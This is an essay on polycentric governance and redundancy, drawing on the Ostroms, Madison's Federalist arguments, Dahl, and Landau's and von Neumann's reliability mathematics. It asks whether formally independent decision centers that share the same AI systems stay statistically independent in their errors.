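# Polycentric governance and redundancy: do many decision centers stay independent when they share the same AI?

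## What is polycentric governance?

Polycentric governance is government by many decision centers that are formally independent and adjust to one another under shared rules. A decision center is a body with its own authority to decide, such as a city, an agency, a court or a legislature. In a monocentric system, one center has the final say over all the others. The standard example of polycentric governance is an American metropolitan area, where cities, counties, state and federal agencies and special districts (single-purpose bodies for services such as water or mosquito control) all govern parts of the same territory, and no metropolitan government has authority over them all.

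The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom built a school of research on polycentric governance at Indiana University, and Elinor Ostrom's 2009 Nobel Prize in economics brought it wider attention. Supporters expect many decision centers to govern better than one, and their case assumes the centers are independent in some sense. The kind of independence matters if cities, agencies and courts all come to rely on the same AI systems, because they can keep their separate legal authority and still make the same mistakes.

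### The quarrel over metropolitan government

The idea came out of a debate about merging local governments. Reformers in the 1950s complained that American metropolitan areas had, in a phrase of the time, "too many governments and not enough government". They saw several agencies doing similar work in the same area, considered this wasteful, and proposed merging the local governments into one. The political scientist Robert Wood called such a single metropolitan government "Gargantua".

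The political scientists Vincent Ostrom and Robert Warren and the economist Charles Tiebout rejected the diagnosis in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961). They argued that nobody should call the pattern pathological before studying how it works. Looking back in *Polycentricity* (1972), Ostrom explained that overlap alone does not prove duplication, because agencies may offer similar services that differ in detail and reach different communities. For instance, the FBI and a city police force both investigate crime, but the FBI does not necessarily duplicate the city force's work.

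The three authors thought that different public services call for organizations of different sizes, so they were not arguing for small government. They granted that Gargantua would suit harbors, airports, mass transit and imported water. They expected it to handle small things badly, because requests would have to go up a long chain of command. A neighborhood might wait two or three years for a sidewalk, even when the residents were paying for it. The article is a theoretical essay with examples from Los Angeles, and it contains no measurements of how merged and unmerged areas perform. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues set out to measure this in the 1970s, in their studies of police departments.

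### Centers that take one another into account

Ostrom (1991) reprinted the whole article in *The Meaning of American Federalism*. The article's definition begins with "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". "Multinucleated" was another candidate for the term, and "pluralism" was passed over because it already referred to society at large.

Formal independence means that no center can legally command another. Two formally independent cities that neighbor each other may still deal with each other every week, or they may ignore each other completely. The authors called how much centers interact an empirical question, to be settled case by case. They reserved the word "system" for centers that do take one another into account, and they named several ways this happens.

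Governments in a polycentric system compete with each other. Where people can see what the next town delivers for its taxes, they can move there or press their own officials to match it. Governments also cooperate and sign contracts. Fire departments around Los Angeles agreed to help each other in large fires, which was easy to arrange because such a fire could strike any of them. Governments also need a way to settle disputes. Water suppliers in southern California that pumped from the same underground basins took theirs to the state courts. They liked courts partly because a judge rules only on the case the parties bring, which limits the judge's role.

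Ostrom later changed one word on this last point. The 1961 text had "central mechanisms" for resolving conflicts, while the reprint has "mediating mechanisms". In a later chapter of the same book, Ostrom explained that there are also noncentral ways to settle conflicts. The old wording could have led a reader to conclude that every polycentric system needs a center.

### Providing a service and producing it

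Ostrom and colleagues distinguished providing a public service from producing it. Providing a service means deciding that a community will have it, at what level, and how to pay for it. Production is the work itself, which for policing includes hiring officers, buying cars, and patrolling the streets. Separating the two gives a small city that wants policing an alternative to running a tiny force of its own or joining a larger government and losing most of its say.

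Their example was Lakewood, a community in Los Angeles County that became a city in 1954. Under the Lakewood Plan, as it came to be called, new cities in the county bought most of their services instead of producing them. For policing, the county set a price for one police car on continuous patrol, including its supporting services, and cities could contract for patrols by that unit. Residents still received policing as a public good, available to everyone in the city. A dissatisfied city could produce a service itself or, for some services, hire a neighboring city or a private firm.

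The arrangement lets each half of the job be done at a different scale. The county can run patrols on a large scale, where equipment and specialists cost less per resident, while a much smaller community decides what to buy. It also makes overlap useful, because a buyer can bargain only if there is more than one seller. The authors observed that the chief administrative officers of Lakewood Plan cities had begun to act like purchasing managers and that the county had changed its procedures in response.

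They acknowledged drawbacks. Nobody can measure a police force's output well, so a city may not know what it is getting for its money. The county could have used funds from services where it had no competitors to undercut rivals in others, so a grand jury had to watch its accounts. Contract officers answer to the county, not the city, and the city loses some of the everyday knowledge about its affairs that its own employees would have passed on. A city that buys a service therefore keeps legal authority over it but gives up some practical control.

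### Polanyi, and the rules that the first definition left out

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist turned philosopher, wrote about polycentric order before Ostrom did, in essays he collected in *The Logic of Liberty* (1951). Ostrom learned of the essays only after the 1961 article had appeared.

Polanyi contrasted two ways of organizing a social task. In a directed order, one authority assigns everyone a part. In a "spontaneous" or polycentric order, many people act on their own judgment and adjust to what the others do. Jacobs (1997), in *Michael Polanyi and Spontaneous Order, 1941-1951*, traces the contrast to a dispute over science. A group of British scientists wanted the government to direct research toward practical social needs, and Polanyi set out to show what they would lose under such direction. Scientists choose their own problems based on what others have found, then publish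 results that lead others to adjust their plans. Polanyi saw judges working in a similar way when they build on earlier judgments, and firms when they respond to each other's prices.

Aligica and Tarko (2012), in *Polycentricity*, quote Polanyi on why even a capable director could not run an inquiry better than the people carrying it out. He argues that nobody knows in advance what the inquiry will find, so it has to proceed one step at a time, and it goes best when the person most competent to judge each step decides on it. A single authority would reduce the group's powers to those of the one person in charge. Polanyi also estimated that placing 100,000 businesses under central control would reduce industry's rate of adjustment, and of production, to 1/100,000 of what it had been. That figure appears to assume that the center can handle no more decisions than one firm can, so the argument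 is stronger as a warning about overload than as an estimate.

Polanyi did not extend the idea to government itself. He assumed that some ruling group would always hold ultimate authority and maintain the framework in which markets, courts and science could run themselves. Ostrom disagreed in his 1972 paper and revised the 1961 definition, which he thought had neglected the role of rules.

He now wrote that polycentric order consists of mutual adjustment within a general system of rules. A market needs laws on property and contracts. Many governments in one region likewise need laws to govern their dealings with each other, whereas a merged government can rely on orders from superiors to subordinates.

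He also asked for free entry, without which the set of centers cannot change as problems do. People who want a service that no existing government supplies must be able to found a new unit under general incorporation laws and require everyone who benefits to pay a share.

The hardest requirement to meet is that rules bind the officials who enforce them, because it is unclear who could hold those officials to the rules. Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century and the jurist John Austin in the nineteenth both concluded that where one body holds ultimate authority, nobody can enforce a constitution against it. Ostrom accepted this reasoning but, drawing on Alexander Hamilton and James Madison, argued that officials can enforce limits on other officials if several bodies hold limited powers and can block each other, and if citizens can take officials to court. He added that legal separation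 alone is not enough, since a party boss who controls every office can run a formally polycentric system as a monocentric one.

All this left Ostrom uneasy with Polanyi's word "spontaneous". In 1991 he wrote that polycentric systems take much deliberate effort to create and maintain, citing the Philadelphia Convention of 1787 as evidence.

### Conditions for efficient performance

Ostrom never claimed that every polycentric system works well. In 1972 he gave three conditions that one has to meet in order to perform efficiently:

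1. The units of government correspond to the scale of the effects that they deal with.
2. Governments develop ways to cooperate on joint activities that benefit all of them.
3. Other arrangements exist for handling and resolving conflicts among governments.

Ostrom and colleagues used smog in the Los Angeles area as an example of a problem too large for a city to manage. Pasadena had severe smog but could do little about it, because the polluted air covered most of southern California. County air pollution districts took over, and when counties also proved too small, the state government stepped in. Matching authority to the scale of a problem can therefore mean moving it to a higher level of government, and the theory does not generally favor the smallest unit.

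The history of water supply around Los Angeles illustrates the value of cooperation between cities. Los Angeles built the region's first major aqueduct alone, and neighboring areas could get the water only by joining the city. Those communities gave up their separate governments for one public good, and the resentment was strong enough to block later projects that lacked their consent. To get water from the Colorado River, the cities bargained as equals through the League of California Cities. They then formed a new Metropolitan Water District, which built the Colorado River aqueduct.

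Pollution is harder to manage because a city that forces its factories to clean up puts them at a disadvantage against factories in the next town. Each city therefore excuses its own inaction by pointing at the others. Talks among neighboring cities work only when nearly all of them agree. When talks fail, someone must be able to impose a decision, but according to the paper, every appeal to a higher level of government moves control away from the localities.

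### Decentralization and fragmentation

Polycentric and decentralized systems differ in who holds authority, although people often use the two terms as synonyms. In a decentralized system, a center delegates authority to lower units and can take it back. Gargantua could open a field office in every neighborhood and let the staff decide about sidewalks, but it would remain monocentric because headquarters could overrule or close any office. A city under the Lakewood Plan, by contrast, bought patrols from a county that had no power to tell it how many to buy.

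Real systems mix polycentric and monocentric elements. American cities hold their charters under state law, so they are independent of the state only to a degree, and in California that independence depended on courts that took local self-rule seriously. Ostrom expected this, writing that a mostly polycentric system may contain monocentric elements and vice versa.

Polycentric governance requires more than many decision centers. Ten towns that empty their sewage into one river, with no court to hear complaints and no habit of negotiating, are fragmented but not polycentric. Tarko (2015), in *Polycentric Governance*, requires common rules or norms that limit both free riding and the harm centers do to outsiders. McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, counts fragmentation as polycentric only when authorities with overlapping jurisdictions keep adjusting to one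 another and forming new ties.

McGinnis goes further and includes good results in his definition, such as efficient scale and a secure basis for self-government. This is risky because if a system has to work well to count as polycentric, no failure can count as evidence against polycentricity. The 1961 definition is more careful because it leaves performance to be tested. McGinnis does at least treat his definition as an ideal, and he lists six ways in which actual systems fall short, including entrenched inequality between groups, failures of coordination, and complexity that makes it hard for citizens to know whom to blame.

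### Two kinds of independence

So far "independent" has meant formal independence, the absence of legal command. Two centers are statistically independent in their errors if a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. In symbols, P(B | A) = P(B), where A is the event that one center decides a question wrongly and B is the event that the other does.

Decision centers can easily be formally independent without being statistically independent. Suppose ten cities buy their patrols from one county. Each city has its own council and may end its contract, and none can give orders to another. If the county trains its deputies badly, policing still gets worse in all ten cities at once. Similarly, if ten cities asked the same AI model the same question and followed its advice, bad advice would lead to worse decisions in all ten.

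Ostrom and his coauthors required only formal independence in their definition, though they had noticed that formally independent governments grow alike. Local administrators who wanted to avoid open conflict exchanged information and negotiated common standards of performance. Ostrom and his coauthors wrote that these professional standards could reduce the variety among local governments, and that information about differences tended to stay hidden. Science has a similar tendency. Jacobs points out that in Polanyi's own account, a few leading scientists influence appointments, publications and funding, so members of an order without a director can still have rather little freedom.

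Some of this convergence is desirable, since it is how good ideas spread between cities. But centers that adjust to one another are also likely to pick up one another's mistakes, and this mutual adjustment is part of what makes a system polycentric. The tension between learning from neighbors and staying different from them therefore existed before AI.

The benefits that supporters claim for polycentric governance depend on different kinds of independence. Fit to local needs depends mainly on formal independence, because a community with its own authority can choose the services it wants rather than accept what suits a whole region. Experimentation requires more than formal independence, because centers learn from one another's policies only if they try different ones. Error correction depends heavily on statistical independence, because a second agency can make up for the first one's failure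 only if the two do not fail together. Protection from domination, the benefit Madison cared about most, requires that no single group gain control of all the centers, whatever their legal standing.

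## Why did Madison think that many factions protect liberty?

James Madison argued for dividing power in the *Federalist* papers, long before anyone used the word "polycentric". He, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay published these essays under the name Publius to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. *The Federalist 10* (1787) explains why a large and varied society is safer for its minorities than a small one. *The Federalist 51* (1788) explains how to divide a government so that its officials restrain each other. Hamilton also claimed to have written the later essay, but internal evidence points to Madison.

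### Living with faction

Madison defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, who share a passion or interest opposed to the rights of others or to the lasting interests of the community. An interest group is therefore a faction only when it wants something unjust. Creditors who want courts to enforce contracts are not a faction, but they become one if they try to strip debtors of their rights.

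Madison saw two ways to remove the causes of faction and rejected both. A government could abolish liberty, which he compared to abolishing air because it feeds fire. Or it could give all citizens the same opinions, passions and interests, which he thought impossible because people reason imperfectly and their self-love colors their opinions. They also differ in their ability to acquire property, so they end up with different amounts and kinds of it. He considered unequal property the most common and durable source of faction, but he added that people also quarrel over religion, rival leaders and even trivial distinctions.

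Madison did not think people could rely on good rulers to solve the problem either. Nobody may judge their own case in court, but legislators do something similar when they pass a law about private debts, because some of them are creditors and others are debtors, and the larger side can be expected to win. Madison granted that an enlightened statesman might balance the two sides fairly but warned that such people will not always be in charge. He concluded that a constitution has to control the effects of faction, since it cannot remove the causes.

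Madison worried less about minority factions than majority ones. A minority faction can obstruct the government and disturb society, but the majority can defeat it by voting. The minority has no such remedy against a majority faction, because voting gives that faction power.

### Barriers of motive and coordination

Madison thought that only two things could stop an oppressive majority. Either most people never share the same oppressive motive at the same time, or those who do share it cannot coordinate well enough to act on it. He used no mathematics, but his reasoning has the form of a product:

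P(oppression) = P(motive) × P(coordination | motive)

Here P(motive) is the chance that a majority shares an oppressive aim, and P(coordination | motive) is the chance that such a majority acts together. If these are one in five and one in ten, the chance of oppression is one in fifty. If better roads and newspapers then raise the chance of coordination to one in two, the chance of oppression rises to one in ten, even though nobody has become more hostile to the minority. A farming crisis could instead raise P(motive) by giving debtors everywhere a common grievance, without making it easier for them to organize.

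A larger republic takes in more kinds of people, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppressing others. Debtors might form a majority in one state and vote to cancel their debts or pay them in worthless paper money. Madison expected such a demand to spread less easily through the whole Union than through one state, just as it spreads less easily through a state than through a county. He made the same point about religion, where many sects protect each other because none is large enough to rule.

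This step assumes that a larger country has more varied interests, and Madison said only that we may presume it does. A large country where nearly everyone grows the same crop may contain fewer distinct interests than a single port city. Divisions can also coincide. If the poor mostly belong to one church and live in one region, while the rich belong to another church and live elsewhere, these divisions form only two camps, and the larger can oppress the smaller. The motive barrier therefore depends on how much people's interests differ, and counting groups can overstate its strength.

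Even when a majority shares an oppressive motive, its members must coordinate to act on it, which is harder in a large republic. In what Madison called a pure democracy, citizens meet in person to govern, so they can see how many others agree and act together. In a large republic, the same people live far apart, and each may not know how many others feel as they do. Madison added that people who know their plan is unjust hesitate to reveal it because they distrust one another, and that this distrust grows with the number of people whose help they need.

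A barrier to coordination also hinders majorities with good aims. The point about distrust partly answers this objection, because if Madison is right, the barrier is higher for unjust plans than for just ones. But it is higher only for people who know they are doing wrong. By his own account, self-love shapes what people believe, so debtors who want to cancel their debts will probably consider this fair and campaign for it openly.

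Madison also expected a large republic to elect better representatives, partly because it has more good candidates for each seat. If one citizen in a hundred would make a good representative, a state with 10,000 citizens and 50 seats has two good candidates per seat, while a union of three million citizens with 100 seats has 300. He also thought that a candidate would find it harder to win a large electorate by bribery and tricks. He admitted that corrupt or factious men may still win office and then betray the people who elected them. In a large republic, representatives can also have too many constituents to know much about local circumstances, so Madison wanted to give national matters to Congress and leave local ones to the state legislatures.

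### The compound republic

Madison distinguished the danger that rulers oppress society from the danger that one part of society wrongs another. A variety of interests protects mainly against the second danger. To control rulers, he relied on dividing the government itself.

Madison argued that each branch of government needs a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of other branches and should not depend on those branches for their pay. If Congress could cut a judge's salary at will, the judge's independence in everything else would be "merely nominal". Madison cared about more than formal independence because a legally separate branch can still have good reason to obey another.

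He then gave officials a personal reason to defend their branch. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", he wrote, meaning that a senator who wants power should want the Senate to be powerful and should resist a president who takes over its work. Because the legislature tends to be the strongest branch in a republic, he wanted to split it into two chambers that were elected differently and connected as little as possible.

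Older theories of divided government relied on social classes. *The 31st Annual McDonald Lecture in Constitutional Studies* (2022) credits Aristotle with firmly establishing the idea of a constitution that mixes rule by one, by the few and by the many, so that rich and poor each have a share of power. Madison's branches all draw their authority from the same people, not from separate classes. Whether they stay separate depends on the rules for choosing officials and on what those officials want.

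Federalism adds another division. In what Madison called the compound republic of America, the people divide power between the national government and the states, and each government divides its share among its own branches. This gives the people a "double security" because the national government and the states check each other, and so do the branches within each government.

However, Madison warned that splitting the Union into more, smaller confederacies would make it easier for majorities to oppress people. For example, he expected Rhode Island, if left on its own, to become so unjust that the factions themselves would call for a ruler independent of the people. A local majority can easily capture a small decision center, so a system of many small centers has many places where oppression could start. The Union limits the damage because a factious leader who takes over one state has trouble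 spreading the movement to the others.

Readers disagree about which part of Madison's argument matters most. According to Kesler (2020), the political theorist Martin Diamond gave the most weight to the size of the republic and the variety of interests within it. Ostrom disputed Diamond's interpretation in a chapter of *The Meaning of American Federalism* and put more weight on having many governments. The two ideas support each other in Madison's own text, because he believed that federalism made such a large republic possible.

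### The Federalist as polycentric design

Vincent Ostrom's *The Political Theory of a Compound Republic* (1971) interprets *The Federalist* as a theory of how to design a constitution. He drew on the book in his 1972 paper on polycentricity. Hamilton and Madison never used that term, but Ostrom argued that their combination of federalism and separated powers fits its definition because no single office has a monopoly over the legitimate use of force.

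Ostrom valued this arrangement mainly because it lets officials and courts enforce a constitution against other officials, but he set further conditions. The government must not be able to change the constitution by ordinary legislation. Citizens need several overlapping governments, so that someone whom a state treats unjustly can seek help from another government. He also thought that some citizens must be willing to break a law they believe unconstitutional and accept punishment if the courts disagree.

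Ostrom's account gives a stronger reason than distance for why factions have trouble coordinating. A bill needs one coalition to pass the House of Representatives, a different one to pass the Senate, and a much larger one to survive a presidential veto. Ostrom expected these coalitions to shift from issue to issue and to be too unstable for any of them to dominate the government for long. Faster communication would weaken the obstacle Madison saw in a large territory, but a group that can communicate instantly still has to win several votes under different rules.

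### The party machine as a hidden center

The design fails if one organization controls the people who hold the offices. Ostrom took this account from Moisei Ostrogorski, who studied political parties around the start of the twentieth century. In a constituency of more than 100,000 people, a campaign costs so much that someone who organizes candidates and elections as a regular business has an advantage over amateurs. This organizer, the party boss, has to cover the costs, but voters have little reason to pay voluntarily for good government because they benefit whether they pay or not. The boss can instead use the powers of government to reward supporters and collect payment, but only if the officials take orders.

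When the mayor, the council and the judges take orders from a political boss, they may keep all their legal powers to block each other but have no intention of using them against the boss. If the boss controls every center, the polycentric system has become monocentric without any change to its constitution.

Madison's treatment of minorities also has a gap, which political machines exploit. He thought that a majority could vote a minority faction down. But elections can bring a minority faction to power, because a small group of organizers can win majorities for its candidates without sharing the voters' interests. The group can also solve the coordination problem for other people, for a price.

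Ostrom replied that no political machine had captured every decision center in the United States in nearly 200 years. Bosses in the late nineteenth century controlled several cities and some states, but even the most successful could not control decisions made elsewhere. As long as elections were honest and rivals could run, a boss also had to offer voters something. Ostrom admitted that the machines caused a good deal of corruption and weakened the enforcement of law. He argued that reform remained possible because some decision centers were always outside the machine's control.

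For the same reason, Ostrom opposed proposals to give the United States disciplined national parties on the British model. In Britain, the party that wins a majority in the legislature also runs the executive. Ostrom thought that adopting this system in America would make it easier to form a single coalition that controls everything, and that peaceful reform would be much harder once such a coalition was in control.

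His reply is convincing about total capture of the United States, but people who live under one captured government can suffer badly even if a thousand others remain free. After Reconstruction, one party ruled the southern states for generations and kept most Black citizens there from voting. Other centers of power existed but did not want to intervene, and for decades the national government did little to stop it.

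The Soviet Union shows that total capture can happen. It was called a union of republics governed by councils ("soviet" means council), but Ostrom described it as an autocracy in which the Communist Party's leaders ruled through strict secrecy and discipline. He used the case to argue that federal wording in a constitution is a weak test of whether a country is federal. Open elections and rival parties, which the Soviet Union lacked, seem to be much of the reason American political bosses' power stayed local.

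### Dahl's objection

The political scientist Robert Dahl examined the logic of Madison's argument in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) by restating it as numbered definitions and hypotheses and filling in assumptions that Madison had left out. The central hypothesis is that any individual or group will tyrannize others unless external checks restrain them. Dahl's restatement defines an external check as a reward or penalty that comes from someone other than the person being restrained, and tyranny as any severe deprivation of a natural right.

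Dahl found problems with the definitions of tyranny. In *The Federalist 47*, Madison had defined it as the accumulation of all legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands. Separating the powers then prevents tyranny by definition, so the argument doesn't show whether separation protects anyone. Dahl's own definition avoids this problem but relies on natural rights, and Madison and his contemporaries never agreed on which rights are natural or how far a government may limit them. Without that agreement, it is hard to say whether a majority that taxes large estates heavily is oppressing the owners or simply governing.

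Madison's evidence was also thin. The central hypothesis is a claim about how people behave, so only experience can test it. Dahl noted that Madison supported it with selected historical examples, such as Greece and Rome, and with the assumption that people pursue power whenever they can.

Dahl went on to argue that Madison overrated constitutional checks and underrated social ones. Wikisum's *Dahl. 1956. Preface to democratic theory*, a set of anonymous student notes, reports more bluntly that he concluded institutional restraints do not matter and social prerequisites do. On either version, a society will restrain its rulers if its members support democratic rules, but without that support rulers can ignore even a well-designed constitution.

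This weakens *The Federalist 51* more than *The Federalist 10*, because a variety of interests is itself a social condition, and Madison relied on it before he discussed ambitious officials. Dahl and Madison disagree even less about aims. According to *Robert Dahl, A Preface to Democratic Theory*, an essay on the book, Dahl's preferred system of "polyarchy" is meant to keep anyone from holding unchecked power, and its moral basis lies in the Madisonian system that he rejects. The objection about rights remains, although people can recognize clear cases of oppression, such as jailing members of a minority religion, without agreeing on a full list of rights.

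### Parties and the separation of powers

The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes raised a more specific objection in "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (2006). Madison expected officials to be loyal to their branch, but politicians in a party system often care more about their party. Members of Congress may gain more when a president of their own party succeeds than when they defend Congress's powers. The branches therefore check each other mainly when different parties control them. *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned*, the Law School Magazine's report on a 2007 lecture by Pildes, summarizes his view that competition between parties, rather than between branches, is the central dynamic of government.

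If this is right, the number of branches may be a poor measure of how many separate wills there are. When one party holds the presidency and both chambers of Congress, loyalty to that party can weaken all the checks between them at once, which engineers would call a common-cause failure. Shared interest may be enough to weaken those checks, even if the president does not command Congress.

The Constitutionalist's blog post *Separation of Powers?* (2021) answers that checking by rival parties is a different mechanism from Madison's. Members of Congress are supposed to protect the powers of Congress regardless of who is president, and when they don't, the separation of powers has broken down. This is a fair account of what Madison wanted, but a weaker defense of his design, because he promised a structure that would work with ordinary ambitious politicians. If ambition regularly leads them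 to side with their party, the structure has not tied their interests to their office as he intended.

Party competition also seems to explain less than Levinson and Pildes suggest. In *The Merits of Faction*, Elinson points out that divided government has become more common in the United States and that the two parties have moved further apart. If party rivalry produced strong checks, Congress should have become better at restraining presidents, but scholars still worry that presidential power has outgrown Congress's ability to check it. Elinson takes this as a sign that much conventional thinking about the separation of powers is wrong. His point does not support Madison's view either, since it suggests that checks can be weak even when different parties hold the branches.

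International evidence better supports the idea that branches keep some independent strength. *Does Power Always Flow to the Executive?* examines 2,020 country-years (one country observed for one year) in democracies and semi-democracies between 1976 and 2014. Legislatures gained power relative to executives as often as they lost it, and the balance was steadiest in robust democracies. But these are averages across countries, and they do not establish what happens when one party controls both branches.

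The best reply to Levinson and Pildes probably comes from federalism and elections. A party that controls Washington still faces states that the other party governs, with their own legislatures, police forces and courts. It also has to win the next election. How many parties compete depends partly on the voting method, as the legal scholar Stephen Gardbaum emphasizes in an article abstract posted on Election Law Blog. He extends Levinson and Pildes's argument to every form of government and criticizes constitutional lawyers for looking only at relations between branches. On this view, someone who wants many independent centers has to care about election rules as much as about the division of legal powers.

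### Domination and error

Madison's argument is about domination, the power of one group to impose its will on others who cannot stop it. Error is a separate problem. If a hundred counties each choose the same faulty design for a water treatment plant, their residents may fall ill even though no faction has gained power over anyone. A party boss, on the other hand, might keep the water clean and the streets repaired while denying residents any say in how their city is run.

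A variety of interests prevents domination because people who want different things will not join in the same scheme. It protects them much less against a false belief that they all share. Creditors and debtors will watch each other closely over a law about debts, but both may trust the same mistaken engineer about a bridge. Rival officials can win votes by exposing each other's mistakes, but one of them has to notice the mistake first.

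## How can overlapping agencies be more reliable than any one of them?

Madison divided power mainly to prevent domination, but the political scientist Martin Landau defended overlapping agencies as a protection against error. In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), he argued that an organization with spare and overlapping parts can keep working when some of those parts fail. Reformers who remove the overlap to streamline government may therefore make it less reliable.

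### The damaged airliner

Landau began with an emergency landing on a flight he had taken. Soon after takeoff, the pilot announced a mechanical failure and landed safely at the nearest airport. When Landau asked him afterwards what had happened, the pilot answered vaguely that something had gone wrong with the rudder and that he had used other features of the aircraft to make up for it. Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because they are very redundant. Redundancy here means that more than one unit can do a job, so the job still gets done if one of them fails.

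Reformers of public administration had a different ideal. As Landau described it, every unit would have a fixed task and fit exactly with the others, making the whole perfectly reliable. But units fail. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, a blog post on US military purchasing that quotes Landau at length, gives the example of a process with 100 steps that all have to work. If each step works 99% of the time, the process succeeds only 36.6% of the time (0.99^100). An independent backup for each step would cut its failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and the process would then succeed about 99% of the time.

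Landau's title mentions both duplication and overlap. Duplication means that several units do the same task, as when a plane carries three identical navigation systems. Overlap means that units with different main tasks can partly stand in for one another. The plane in the rudder story had no second rudder and relied on overlap instead. A pilot with a damaged rudder can still turn by banking the wings, for example.

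Overlap often costs less than duplication, since the unit that stands in already has other work to do. It also offers some protection against design flaws. A second rudder of the same design might jam for the same reason as the first, but the wings work differently. Landau thought redundancy made a system adaptable as well as reliable. He admired living organisms, whose highly redundant networks can detect a fault, work around it, and then repair or block the faulty part. But a stand-in usually does the job less well. For example, a county sheriff's deputies can answer calls when a city's police are overwhelmed, but may not know the streets.

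Redundancy also helps people notice errors, because they can compare one unit's work with another's. According to Acquisition Talk, the US Defense Department was paying more than $400 million on average for a rocket launch, and nobody could know that this was too much until SpaceX built its own rocket and offered launches to low orbit for under $100 million. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the launches, but a buyer with only one supplier would have had no second price to compare.

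### The arithmetic of independent agencies

Suppose that three agencies all test a city's water, and that each misses a case of contamination one time in ten. If their failures are statistically independent, the chance that all of them miss it is the product of the separate chances:

P(all fail) = pⁿ = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If n agencies fail independently, each with probability p, the chance that they all fail is pⁿ. If one agency misses the contamination one time in 10, two will both miss it one time in 100, and three will all miss it one time in 1,000. Each new agency costs about as much as the last but divides the failure rate by ten. Landau stated the general rule that arithmetic increases in redundancy yield geometric increases in reliability.

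The formula fits jobs where one success is enough. A single alarm will do for contaminated water, if the city acts on it. On other questions the agencies may give conflicting answers, for instance on whether an old bridge is safe, and someone has to choose between them. One solution is to follow the majority. The majority of three is wrong if exactly two agencies are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

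P(majority wrong) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

With p = 0.1, this comes to 2.8%. With five agencies, the majority would be wrong about 0.9% of the time.

A majority vote helps only if each agency is right more than half the time. If each is wrong 60% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 64.8% of the time, which is worse than relying on one. Both formulas also assume that the agencies' errors are independent. If the three always failed together, they would all miss the contamination one time in ten, and the city would gain no reliability by paying for the second and third agencies.

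### Von Neumann's proof and its conditions

Landau took his rule from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had asked how a computer or a nervous system can work reliably with unreliable parts. Von Neumann answered in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures from 1952 that were published in 1956. His basic method was to feed the same information to three identical machines and accept the majority answer.

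He derived the formula for a majority of three, but he also allowed for mistakes by the part that counts the votes. If that part reports the opposite of the majority with probability ε, the chance of a wrong result is:

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³)

Governments face the same problem, because somebody has to act on the agencies' advice. Suppose three agencies are each wrong 10% of the time, and a minister who means to follow the majority does the opposite by mistake 8% of the time. The final decision is then wrong 10.4% of the time, slightly more often than a single agency. Von Neumann showed that if the vote-counting part errs one time in six or more, repeated rounds of voting bring the system ever closer to a coin toss. He also noted that when the result comes from one final part, the system cannot be more reliable than that part, so extra agencies cannot make up for a careless minister.

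To escape this limit, von Neumann replaced every single line in the machine with a bundle of lines. The machine counted a signal as clear only if at least 93% of the lines in the bundle agreed. He assumed that each basic part fails 0.5% of the time and estimated how often the bundle as a whole would fail:

| Lines in the bundle | Chance that the bundle fails |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7% |
| 2,000 | 0.26% |
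| 3,000 | 0.025% |

Each additional thousand lines cuts the failure rate about tenfold, which is the geometric return that Landau described. But von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need about 14,000 copies of every line to run for eight hours between errors. He called the technique impractical for the technology of his day.

Landau was more hopeful and wrote that the costs might be "quite manageable". His claim is easier to defend for agencies than for vacuum tubes. Von Neumann's computer had to complete 14 trillion operations without a mistake, while a government may gain a lot from just a second or third agency, though an extra agency costs far more than an extra wire.

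To keep the mathematics simple, von Neumann assumed that parts fail independently, though he said that an assumption of dependent failures would be "a good deal more realistic". Even in his idealized machine, lines that had just split off from one source all carried the same errors, so he added components that shuffled the lines before the next vote to maintain independence. Without the shuffling, errors could build up instead of canceling out. Government has no standard equivalent of these components. Agencies that hire from the same schools and read the same reports may drift toward the same mistakes without anyone noticing.

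### The case against efficiency

Landau returned to the subject in *The arrogance of optimism* (1988), a working paper with the political scientist Donald Chisholm. They called efficiency, meaning producing a given output at the lowest cost, the most pernicious doctrine in public administration. They argued that managers who cut people and machines to the bare minimum also remove the spare capacity that absorbs mistakes, so the failure of one part can endanger everything else. They did not object to finding cheaper ways to run an organization that already works.

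For example, Chrysler installed an assembly line in 1983 that kept no inventory of parts. A week after the *New York Times* reported on the line, a strike at the company idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike, because those plants had no parts in stock. The strike cost Chrysler tens of millions of dollars.

Landau and Chisholm's main example was NASA. Managers of the Apollo program in the 1960s expected things to go wrong. They developed alternative designs in parallel and provided backups for all critical components, and a unit outside the chain of command reviewed every critical decision, including launches. For the space shuttle, managers cut parallel development and testing to avoid the attention that cost overruns attract. The cuts did not save money in the end. Each launch cost $279 million, compared with NASA's original inflation-adjusted estimate of $40 million. In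 January 1986 the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch because O-ring seals in one of its booster rockets had failed. All seven people on board died.

The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only two programs, and a fire on the ground killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. Landau and Chisholm also collected cases of lean organizations that failed, but they didn't ask how many lean organizations do well. They claimed that spending on reliability pays for itself over a system's lifetime. Part of their evidence was that one reliability engineer knew of no program that had spent too much on it.

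Advocates of redundancy did not want to duplicate everything. Engineers work out how each part of a system could fail and what would happen next, then add backups where a failure would be disastrous. That is why a Boeing 747 has three inertial navigation systems, two pilots and an autopilot. By the same reasoning, a city might want several ways to detect contaminated water but only one office that issues dog licenses.

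Landau and Chisholm also valued overlap as a source of honest information. President Franklin Roosevelt kept his agencies' jurisdictions overlapping, encouraged them to compete, and checked official reports against unofficial ones, though many critics thought this was sloppy. Dean Rusk, who was secretary of state during the Vietnam War, handled conflicting reports differently. When the *New York Times* reported that Buddhists had taken over the radio station in the city of Hue, Rusk called the American consul there, who denied it. Rusk believed the consul, who worked for him, and denounced the newspaper for lying. The consul later admitted that the report was true, but he had sensed that Rusk did not want to hear it.

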